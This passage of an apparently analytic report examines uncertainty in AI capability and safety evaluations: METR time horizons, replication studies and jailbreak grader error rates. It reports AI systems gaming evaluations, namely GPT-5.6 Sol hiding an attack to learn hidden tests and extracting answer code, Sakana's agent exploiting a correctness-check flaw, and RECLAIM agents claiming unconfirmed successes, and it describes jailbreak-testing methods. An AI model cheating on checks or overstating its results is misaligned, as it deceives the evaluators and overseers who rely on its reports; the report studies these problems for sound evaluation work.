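| METR's standard curve, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these changes lower the figure, but others raise it. METR averages the times of successful attempts with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow people. The ordinary mean would make the average times about 25% longer, according to a post by a METR researcher. METR also ignores people who gave up, although their attempts suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times imply. ErnestScribbler (2026) reports in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that counting failed human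 attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. That would raise the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to between 15 and 18 hours.

The growth rate is more stable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. AI wrote nearly all of the code for that analysis, and nobody could test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would affect the trend. The choice of tasks changed the doubling time more than those variations did. When METR adopted a larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

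At the same time, METR switched its evaluation software from its own Vivaria to the open-source Inspect, and compared the two on identical tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated time horizon was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, but both estimates have wide confidence intervals. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

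The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of how difficult it is for a model. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve that doesn't assume difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

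Longer tasks would reduce the dependence on the shape of the curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers score. The judgement tasks are closer to real research, but their results depend on what the scorers consider useful.

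### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced an even wider range of estimates. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. Tabbit's summary of the evaluation gives two examples: Sol hid an attack in an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests, and it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

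METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours under that rule. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Discarding them gave about 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours in Tabbit's summary. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder notes, so the two higher figures are far beyond what the suite can measure.

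Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the work as intended, but it understates ability if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing grade by any means. According to The Decoder, METR doesn't think Sol is far ahead of other leading models, so it evidently doesn't take the 270 hours at face value.

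The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, is a sensible default for someone deciding how much work to hand to a model. It is less suitable for an inability argument about cyberattacks, because it lowers a model's score for breaking into its own test environment, even though the model has shown some of the skill in question. A developer should at least report how many attempts it reclassified and the result under each rule. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR flags suspicious attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, then has several people review them. Any cheating that this process misses still counts as success.

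### Seeds and small samples

Henderson's experiment retrained the algorithm with each new seed. Developers of large language models can't afford to do this, so evaluators usually repeat the test on one trained model, which measures how much that model's results vary from one attempt to the next. This is mostly enough for a safety case, because the case concerns that particular model.

More runs help less than people might expect. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

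$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{tasks}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{k}\right)}$$

If the model passes the mixed tasks half the time, the variance between tasks is 0.167 and the average variance between runs is 0.083. On 100 such tasks, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points with one run and 4.2 with six runs, the number METR uses. More runs could never bring it below 4.1, so reducing it further would require more tasks. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, because both models tend to fail the same ones.

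Small samples are a particular problem for claims that a model cannot do something. If a model fails all of *n* independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about 3/*n*. A model that fails all 40 challenges in a cyber test could still succeed 7% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with 50 similar targets would almost certainly break into at least one if the attempts were independent. The researcher at METR estimates that measuring success rates of 99% would take about 300 very different tasks at each task length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Lowering the upper limit to 1% for a model that always fails would take the same number of tasks.

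### Errors, choices and confidence intervals

The regularisation term was an error because METR's code didn't do what METR intended. Whether to include public tasks or use only private ones is a choice, and either option is defensible. Once someone finds an error, the analyst should correct it and replace the old figure. For a choice, the analyst should show the result under each reasonable option, as METR did for Opus 4.6. Analysts should also make these choices before they see the results, or they may pick whichever option suits them.

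It isn't always clear whether a setting is a mistake or a reasonable choice. OpenAI considered the loss of reasoning in the ARC-AGI-3 harness a poor setting, while ARC Prize had deliberately kept its interface minimal. In METR's case, a related penalty might even have been justified, since METR found that pulling every model's slope towards the average, instead of towards zero, improved the predictions.

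A confidence interval doesn't account for coding errors or choices of method. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from its own tasks and attempts and refitting the curve each time. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind. But every refit before March 2026 used the same code, with the same mistaken penalty, which shifted all the refitted horizons of a strong model, and therefore the interval, in the same direction. Every refit also uses the same type of curve, human times and rule on cheating, so the interval doesn't show how much other choices would change the horizon.

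More data can make a biased result more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. If a fixed bias is as large as the standard error, a 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time. With four times as many tasks, the standard error halves while the bias stays the same, and the interval contains the true value only 48% of the time.

METR says most reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6 stay within its confidence interval. This is mainly because the interval is so wide, often a factor of 2 in each direction. It could stop being true as METR adds tasks and the interval narrows. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the estimates under the other two rules are both outside it. Anthropic makes the same point about memory limits, whose effect adds to the one or two points that a simple interval allows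 for chance.

A safety case that gives one score with its interval therefore leaves out a large part of the uncertainty. For an inability argument, the developer should look for the reasonable harness, resource limits and analysis that give the highest score, and check whether that score is still below the threshold. If the threshold were a horizon of 16 hours, Opus 4.6 would stay below that threshold under every analysis in the table, but it could exceed it if METR counted the people who gave up.

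## Counting failed replications and overturned claims

A result can pass every earlier check and still fail when another team repeats the work. That team may attempt a reproduction, rerunning the original code on the original data, or a replication, testing the claim with independent code or data. A replication can also expose mistakes in the original code. The success rate was 64% in one well-known count and 18% in a recent one. Neither figure measures how many claims are true, because an attempt can also fail when the paper omits a detail or the replicator makes a mistake.

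### One person's attempts at 255 papers

For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reimplement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code. The papers date from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new algorithm. Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%) and failed with 93.

Raff's definition of success was fairly generous. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper reported that its method ran 700 times faster, he accepted 300 times, because such figures depend heavily on how efficiently both programs are written. Another definition can give a very different rate. Gundersen and Kjensmo had earlier put reproducibility at 26%, but they checked whether papers documented what they thought a replicator would need, without trying to replicate any results.

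Raff worked alone and chose papers that interested him, many of them for a software library. Some described famous algorithms that others had already rebuilt and explained in lecture notes, which made success more likely. He also excluded any paper if he had seen its code before reproducing the result, which probably raised his success rate too, since people are most likely to look at the code when they are stuck. On the other hand, he was not an expert in every topic. He never succeeded with a paper on fairness or Bayesian methods, or with one that needed a cluster of computers.

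Help from the original researchers may have mattered a great deal. Raff emailed questions about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 for which he got a reply, and only 1 of the other 24. If everyone had replied and he had succeeded at the same rate, his total would have risen from 162 to about 181 papers, or 71% of those he tried. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who answer questions may also write clearer papers, and Raff notes that a reply may have motivated him more.

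The number of failed replications also depends on when the replicator gives up. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure in a shorter study. He suggests recording how long each paper takes to replicate instead of sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible.

Raff did not record why each attempt failed, but he recalled that the main reasons were unclear notation, missing steps, gradients the reader had to derive, and settings that seemed minor but changed the results. He rarely suspected that a result was false. The 36.5% failure rate is therefore better evidence of how clearly researchers describe their methods than of how often their results are wrong.

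### When the code runs but the claim fails

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to rerun 18 recent neural-network methods for recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. All 18 came from leading conferences, and 7 could be rerun with reasonable effort. Simpler methods, when properly tuned, often beat 6 of those 7, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

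The 11 methods they could not rerun may work as described. The 6 are stronger evidence of a wrong claim, because the code ran and the methods still did not deliver the progress their inventors reported. The original comparisons used weak baselines, meaning poorly chosen or badly tuned versions of the existing methods. Rerunning the original code would not reveal this, since it would use the same baselines.

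Rerunning an experiment also doesn't remove data leakage, in which information from the test enters training and the model appears to predict things it has partly seen. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. An error rate can't be calculated from these figures because the survey collected cases from fields where someone had already found leakage, and there is no count of all the papers that might have had it.

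The blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) discusses Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier re-analysis of four political-science studies. The studies had reported that complex models predicted civil wars far better than older statistical methods, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan fixed errors in the studies. Several of them used k-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into k parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the data cover many years, the model may train on later years and then be tested on earlier ones. Forward chaining prevents this by training only on years before those being tested.

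### AI agents as replicators

AI agents have made replication cheap enough to attempt hundreds of times. In *RECLAIM* (2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues had four agents try to replicate 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, at an average cost of about $12 per attempt. For each paper, the researchers fixed in advance one number that supports the central claim, how close the agent had to come to it, and a time limit of up to 96 hours on a high-end graphics chip.

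The papers differ in how much the original researchers released. For 34 papers, the agent had code, data and trained models. For another 33 it had to train the model itself, and for the remaining 33 it had to write its own code. A separate language model graded each attempt from its logs and outputs and treated the agent's report as unverified.

The agents reproduced the target in 73 of 400 attempts (18%). The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with everything, 27% of those without a trained model, and 12% of those without code, where Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better at 15%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of cost, so these rates don't show what the best available agents can do.

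The overall rate also depends on the mix of papers. The three groups are about equal in size by design, but papers without code are much rarer at the conference. Weighting DeepSeek's results by the conference's mix raises its success rate from 27% to about 30%.

Most of the failures give no evidence about whether the papers' results are correct. Salunkhe and colleagues assigned a cause to 299 failed attempts. In 223 of them, the agent went wrong before it had fairly tested the claim. For example, it ran the wrong experiment, could not install the software, or rebuilt the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In the other 76, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the allowed range. Even for these 76, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was the agent's mistakes or differences in random seeds or hardware, because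 no human repeated the experiments on the same computers.

Counting attempts rather than papers also makes the papers look worse. If one agent reproduces a result and three fail, the count includes three failures for a result that has been reproduced. The published figures imply that between 28 and 73 of the 100 papers had at least one successful attempt.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday specifically for replication. Their 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent sees a paper with one figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics chip to recreate the figure. If the full experiment is too large, the agent may run a smaller version that still tests the claim.

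A language model then scores the work between 0 and 1 on five criteria, such as how well it supports the paper's claim and whether the agent cheated. Faraday had a higher average score than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, most of which it had trained on, and on 60% of held-out tasks from other sciences. These percentages compare the agents' scores and do not measure how many results Faraday replicated.

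Experts disagree about what a good replication looks like. Falck and colleagues asked people with research experience to rank the same replication attempts. Agreement between two people averaged only 0.30, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). The tasks were harder than usual to judge because the researchers had picked ones on which two versions of their automatic judge disagreed. Still, with any pass mark, whether some attempts counted as successes or failures would have depended on who judged them.

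Every agent scored lower on more recent papers, but this may not mean that research is getting less reliable. Falck and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less material about recent papers and that newer experiments are harder to scale down to an hour. They also report that Faraday failed on several results they are confident were sound and honestly reported, and they do not claim that any of its failures points to a fundamental problem in the original research.

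### A public challenge with conflicting verdicts

A much larger test used papers from ICML 2026. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructed coding agents to test each paper's major claims, and people then competed for awards. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

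This share grows with the number of claims in each paper, and the organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. If the agents had tested all 16 and wrongly rejected just 1.6% of them, with independent errors, about 23% of the papers would have had a rejected claim even if every claim were true. Some rejections were clearly right, such as those of a flawed theorem about robustness and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler added to make inputs equally long. Review showed that other rejections were wrong.

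Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In an unofficial count, a commenter on a post by the participant ProCreations found 405 individual claims with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. In the commenter's example, a mathematical statement covered a range of values, including the endpoint. One agent tested the endpoint and found a counterexample. Another tested several values below it, attributed a miss near the endpoint to slow convergence, and confirmed the statement. The example shows how two agents can receive opposite verdicts that are each reasonable given the evidence they supplied. If the counterexample is correct, the statement is false, however many other values confirm it.

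### What a failed attempt says about a claim

The connection between a success rate and the share of false claims depends on the replicator's skill. Let *R* be the success rate, φ the share of tested claims that are false, *r* the share of true claims that the replicator manages to confirm, and *s* the share of false claims that the replicator confirms by mistake. The correction for an imperfect checker, with failed attempts in place of flagged papers, then becomes

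$$\varphi = \frac{r - R}{r - s}$$

If Raff never confirmed a false claim, the share of papers that were wrong depends on how many of the true claims he could confirm. The share is 36.5% if he could confirm all of them, 21% if he could confirm 80%, and zero if he could confirm only 63.5%. Under the same assumption, DeepSeek's 41% success rate on the papers that came with everything means that between zero and 59% of their claims were false.

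A replicator's *s* is not always zero. RECLAIM's agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed only 73 across all attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 alone claimed 43, of which the grader confirmed 10. A report that a result "replicates" therefore needs checking too.

Researchers can measure *r* by giving the replicator results they already know to be sound. CORE-Bench does this for reruns of released code, because it includes only papers with reproducible results. But Claude Opus 4.5's first score there was 42%, which later became 95%, so using the first score as its *r* would have been a bad underestimate.

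A failed replication is only weak evidence against a claim if the replicator often fails to confirm true claims. Suppose that 10% of claims are false and that false claims never replicate. If the replicator confirms 41% of true claims, one failure raises the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 16%, and four independent failures raise it to 48%. If the replicator confirms 85% of true claims, one failure raises it to 43%. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, similarly notes that several teams may have to show that a result is false before researchers change their minds. Four failed runs of the same agent would be weaker evidence than four independent failures, because the runs are likely to fail for the same reason.

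In an inability argument, as in a failed replication, the testers may have given up too soon. RECLAIM's failed attempts used only 29% of their chip time on average. A failure is more informative if the developer first shows that its testers and harness succeed at a comparable task that the model can certainly do.

### Re-testing claimed improvements

Many papers claim that a new method beats an older one. Such a claim can be wrong even if every score in the paper is correct, because the researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully or picked a lucky run.

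Two 2025 studies re-examined reported gains in language models' reasoning from reinforcement learning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that many of these gains shrank considerably under a standard set-up with repeated runs. The 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a popular test, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers and found that most reported lower scores for the model before this training than others had measured. Some or all of the improvement could therefore have come from better formatting or settings when testing the trained model, rather than better reasoning.

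Weak comparisons can mislead researchers for years. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent deep reinforcement learning papers, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms did not improve on earlier ones as claimed.

A dispute over a method called min-p shows how a claimed gain can disappear. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one according to a rule called a sampler. The common top-p sampler keeps only the most probable words, adding them in order until their probabilities total *p*. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top word's, and claimed that it produces text that is both better and more varied. The paper received the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025.

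In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data from the original min-p paper. People had scored texts from three samplers, but the original paper left out the scores for one of them, a third of the total, without disclosing this. It also claimed that min-p did better than top-p in all settings, based on one statistical test that pooled them. Such a test can only show that min-p did better on average, and the pool included a setting that used a poor value of *p* for top-p.

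Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests, one for each combination of two measures, three temperatures and two rival samplers. Min-p was significantly better in 5 of them at the usual 5% level. Only one stayed significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% threshold by 12.

In a comparison graded by a language model, Nguyen and colleagues also tuned min-p more than the other samplers, trying about twice as many settings as for top-p and about ten times as many as for the basic sampler. Reporting the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a method with ten tries will seem to beat an equally good one with a single try. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave each sampler the same number of tries in a large set of tests on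 GSM8K, min-p was no better than the others. When they repeated the tests with a different prompt format, it was better on only 2 of 12 models.

The criticism came about eleven months after the original paper. Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 49,000 software projects used min-p, and ran a second study with human judges, but they kept their main conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues read the second study as further evidence against that conclusion. Their analysis shows that the published evidence does not support min-p's claimed advantage, but it does not show that min-p is worse than the alternatives.

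### Why retractions give only a minimum

Retractions, or formal withdrawals of published papers, are easy to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used them in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) to estimate how often scientific arguments are seriously flawed. They needed the estimate because a calculated risk of one in a billion means little if the calculation is much more likely than that to be wrong.

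They drew on a 2007 study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues. Journals had retracted about 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. Prominent journals get more scrutiny, so Cokol and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what the retraction rate would be if every journal got as much. Their estimate was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, roughly 16 to 160 times the actual rate.

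Ord and colleagues treat even this as a lower bound. A serious flaw may go unnoticed, or people may notice it but consider it too minor for retraction. On the other hand, some retractions are for misconduct, although 62% of those between 1982 and 2002 were for unintentional errors. The raw retraction rate is the share of papers with a serious flaw, multiplied by the share of those flaws that somebody finds and the share of found flaws that lead to retraction. If one paper in ten were seriously flawed, someone found one flaw in ten, and one found flaw in a hundred led to retraction, the rate would be 10 in 100,000, not far from the figure for MEDLINE.

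The last of these shares is probably very small at machine-learning conferences. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no regular way to attach a correction. Nobody can force researchers to withdraw a paper, and few do so voluntarily, even when they admit a mistake.

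Critics have little reason to publish what they find. In one case, a researcher discovered that a paper on a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned competing algorithm. He described the problem on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought other researchers would not value the work. Published criticism may also reach few readers. One critique of a famous paper has received 2% as many citations as the original. A paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible.

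A low retraction rate at these conferences is therefore almost no evidence that their papers are reliable. If AI papers were retracted at MEDLINE's raw rate, we would expect only 0.16 retractions among the 2,500 that Bianchi and colleagues audited. Their checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in more than a quarter of those papers.

### How long four wrong claims stood

Some errors last because people reuse a formula without deriving it again. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and a second model, the reward model, picks the one it scores highest. Researchers measure how far this moves the output from the model's normal behaviour with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In 2020, OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* gave the divergence as

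$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

About four years later, Mroueh and, separately, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, choosing the best of 16 changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 1.84. Other researchers had used the formula to study what happens when a system is tuned too hard to score well on a reward model. The proposal for a refutations track found no work checking whether those studies' conclusions change.

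A claim from neuroscience also lasted about four years. A 2018 paper in *Nature*, followed by two at NeurIPS, reported that networks trained to track their own position naturally develop activity patterns like those in mammals' brains. In 2022 Schaeffer and other researchers showed that the patterns came from choices the designers had built into the networks, not from the task. Schaeffer also co-wrote the proposal that describes this case, and other co-authors wrote some of the critiques behind its other examples. The proposal describes itself as partly anecdotal and says that most of its stories probably have another side.

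More conspicuous claims were overturned much faster. In June 2023 a preprint reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompts, could answer every question without images in a test drawn from MIT's mathematics and engineering courses. Within days, three MIT students found that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so a perfect score should have been impossible. Some prompts contained worked examples nearly identical to the question. GPT-4 also graded its own answers against the key, and the procedure tried new prompts until GPT-4 accepted an answer, so it could get a four-option question right by elimination. The preprint was later withdrawn.

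In February 2025 Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote programs for graphics chips. The company said the agent often made them 10 to 100 times faster. Within about a day, outside users tested the programs and found one that was slower than the original. Sakana AI acknowledged that its agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results, so a program could appear fast by skipping the work. The tasks came from KernelBench, whose correctness tests Zhu and colleagues also found too weak.

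The two errors that were corrected quickly were in surprising claims with a large audience, and outsiders could examine the questions or run the programs. The older errors were in technical details that few people had reason to recheck. A confidential test of dangerous capabilities has a small audience and no public data, so an error in it could easily last as long as the one in the KL formula.

### Seven rates with no meaningful average

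The failure rates in the table average about 44%, but that number does not describe any group of results. Some rates are shares of papers, while others are shares of algorithms or attempts. In RECLAIM, one paper contributes four attempts, and in the ICML challenge, a paper with many claims has more chances to fail. The samples also differ, since one reflects a single person's interests and another draws on a whole biomedical database.

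A failed replication can mean that the claim is false, that its description is incomplete, or that the replicator made a mistake. Raff's rate and RECLAIM's results on papers without code are the most useful evidence on whether a team could rebuild a published evaluation from its description. The recommender study is more relevant to a claim that a new safeguard beats an old one, because it tested whether reported gains held up in a fair comparison. Its result of 6 out of 7 comes from a very small sample in a single field, so it is a reason to check the baseline but not an estimate of how many safeguards fail.

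| Source | What counts as a failure | Rate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | One person could not rebuild the paper's method | 93 of 255 papers (36.5%) | Unclear description, limited time or expertise |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Method could not be rerun with reasonable effort | 11 of 18 methods (61%) | Missing code or data |
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Simpler methods often beat the rerun method | 6 of 7 methods (86%) | Small sample from one field |
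| Salunkhe and colleagues | Agent did not reproduce the chosen number | 327 of 400 attempts (82%) | Mostly the agents' own mistakes |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Agent ran a faithful experiment but missed the number | 76 of 400 attempts (19%) | Agent error, random seeds, hardware |
| Abid | At least one claim falsified or contested | 23% of 2,226 papers | Many claims per paper, wrong verdicts |
| Ord and colleagues | Journal retracted the paper | 6.3 in 100,000 papers (0.006%) | Misconduct; most flaws never lead to retraction |

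## Errors found in safety evaluations and in developers' own pipelines

Most of the error rates so far come from research papers and tests of general ability. Safety evaluations run on similar harnesses and can fail in the same ways, so those rates are a reasonable starting point for faults such as broken environments. They are a poor guide to grading errors, because many safety tests have no answer key. Graders must decide whether a reply is harmful or whether the model refused, and people disagree about both. Wang and colleagues' automated audit flagged safety tasks far more often than coding tasks, partly because it rated the safety tasks' graders as unreliable. Several research groups have compared such graders with human labels.

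### How often graders misjudge harmful replies

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. To test how well a model resists, researchers send it many such prompts and usually have another language model grade the replies. The test overstates the danger if the grader flags a harmless reply and understates it if the grader passes a harmful one.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports high error rates for its grader, a combination of several models. On 859 replies labelled by people, the grader flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies as harmful and passed 16.4% of the harmful ones. The researchers had tuned it to miss few harmful replies, which tends to produce more false flags. The human labels are also uncertain, because one person labelled all but the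 first 40 replies. Nine people labelled those 40 and largely agreed on the verdicts.

These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. Across the eight models tested, the grader flagged 11.1% of replies to plain requests and 18.7% of replies to jailbreaks. A grader that flags 37.9% of harmless replies would flag about that share even if every reply were harmless. The correction formula for an imperfect checker therefore gives a negative share of harmful replies. The labelled replies were probably harder to grade than typical ones, many of which may be plain refusals. If the grader flags harmful replies at least as often as harmless ones, it wrongly flags at most about 19% of the harmless replies to the benchmark's jailbreaks.

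Grading errors also shrink the measured effect of an attack, even if the errors are equally common with and without the attack. With the published error rates, a real increase of 10 percentage points in harmful replies would be measured as 4.6 points. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised replies that the grader could not read.

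FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, built a grader that makes the opposite trade-off. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had a model score each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all three scores were high enough. On 600 labelled replies, this grader counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology, it missed 33% of successful ones. The leaderboard counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average with this grader, so it could easily fail to qualify as universal.

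The 23.6% may be too low. For two of the four models, Timm and colleagues balanced the sample between replies the grader had flagged and replies it had passed. When a grader passes most replies, the successes it missed make up a larger share of all successes than in a balanced sample. The researchers also rechecked only the human labels that disagreed with the grader, which can raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

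By Lee and colleagues' reasoning about imperfect checkers, this grader overstates the share of harmful replies when the true share is below about 9% and understates it above that. If the true share is 2%, the grader would correctly flag 1.5% of all replies and wrongly flag another 2.3%, for a total of 3.8%. A developer might then have people recheck the flagged replies, because there are few of them. This would remove the false flags and leave 1.5%, which is too low because nobody has looked for harmful replies among those that passed. A developer who wants to claim that safeguards work should therefore also have people grade a random sample of the replies that passed.

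A grader's accuracy depends on its design as well as on the model inside it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published graders on the same two sets of labelled replies, using the same language model for the five that need one. The most accurate, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in the first set and 3.9% in the second. JADES and the first set came from the same team, which may have favoured it, but JADES also did best on the second set.

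A simpler grader, from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, asks the model for one overall verdict. On Mu's second set, which had 73 successful jailbreaks among 330 replies, its verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged as successful jailbreaks really were. Mu's figures imply that it flagged 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 successful jailbreaks.

Early studies used an even simpler method and counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no standard refusal phrase. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword grader with one based on GPT-4. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful replies, but the keyword grader flagged 53.2% of the harmless replies as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the GPT-4 grader.

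| Grader | Harmless or failed replies flagged (overstates danger) | Harmful replies passed (understates danger) |
|---|---|---|
| Several models combined (Maple and colleagues) | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| Three scores that must all be high (Timm and colleagues) | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| JADES, two sets (Mu) | 5.8% and 3.9% | about 10% and 8%, implied |
| JailbreakBench, second set (Mu) | about 12%, implied | about 25%, implied |
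| GPT-4 (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) | 4.8% | 13.2% |
| Keywords (*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*) | 53.2% | 13.2% |

### Hard replies and repeated attempts

A grader's measured accuracy depends heavily on which replies the researchers choose. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels for 6,642 replies, all of which one grader had already flagged as harmful. Four other graders did only slightly better than chance on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Because the set leaves out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, this result doesn't mean that graders guess at random in an ordinary test.

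Of the replies that the fifth grader flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of its flags were correct. The paper prints 78% beside the harmful replies and 22% beside the harmless ones, but the counts imply the reverse. So does the paper's remark that the lowest harm scores were the most common. Nobody labelled the replies that this grader had passed, so its miss rate is unknown.

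False flags distort results most when an attack makes many attempts. One method in the study tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and standard practice counts a success if the grader flags any of the replies. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 and its errors are independent, this method would appear to succeed on 63% of requests to a model that never complied. In one comparison, the method fell from the most successful to the least successful after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

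Adding more graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On some requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that panels of graders were more robust than most single graders, but that apologies in a reply and the order of the replies influenced even the best panel. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to replies, such as a different style, could make a grader miss a larger share of the harmful ones, by up to 24 percentage points. If a developer trains a model to write in a more cautious style, its measured safety could improve partly because the grader misses more harmful replies.

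### Counting refusals

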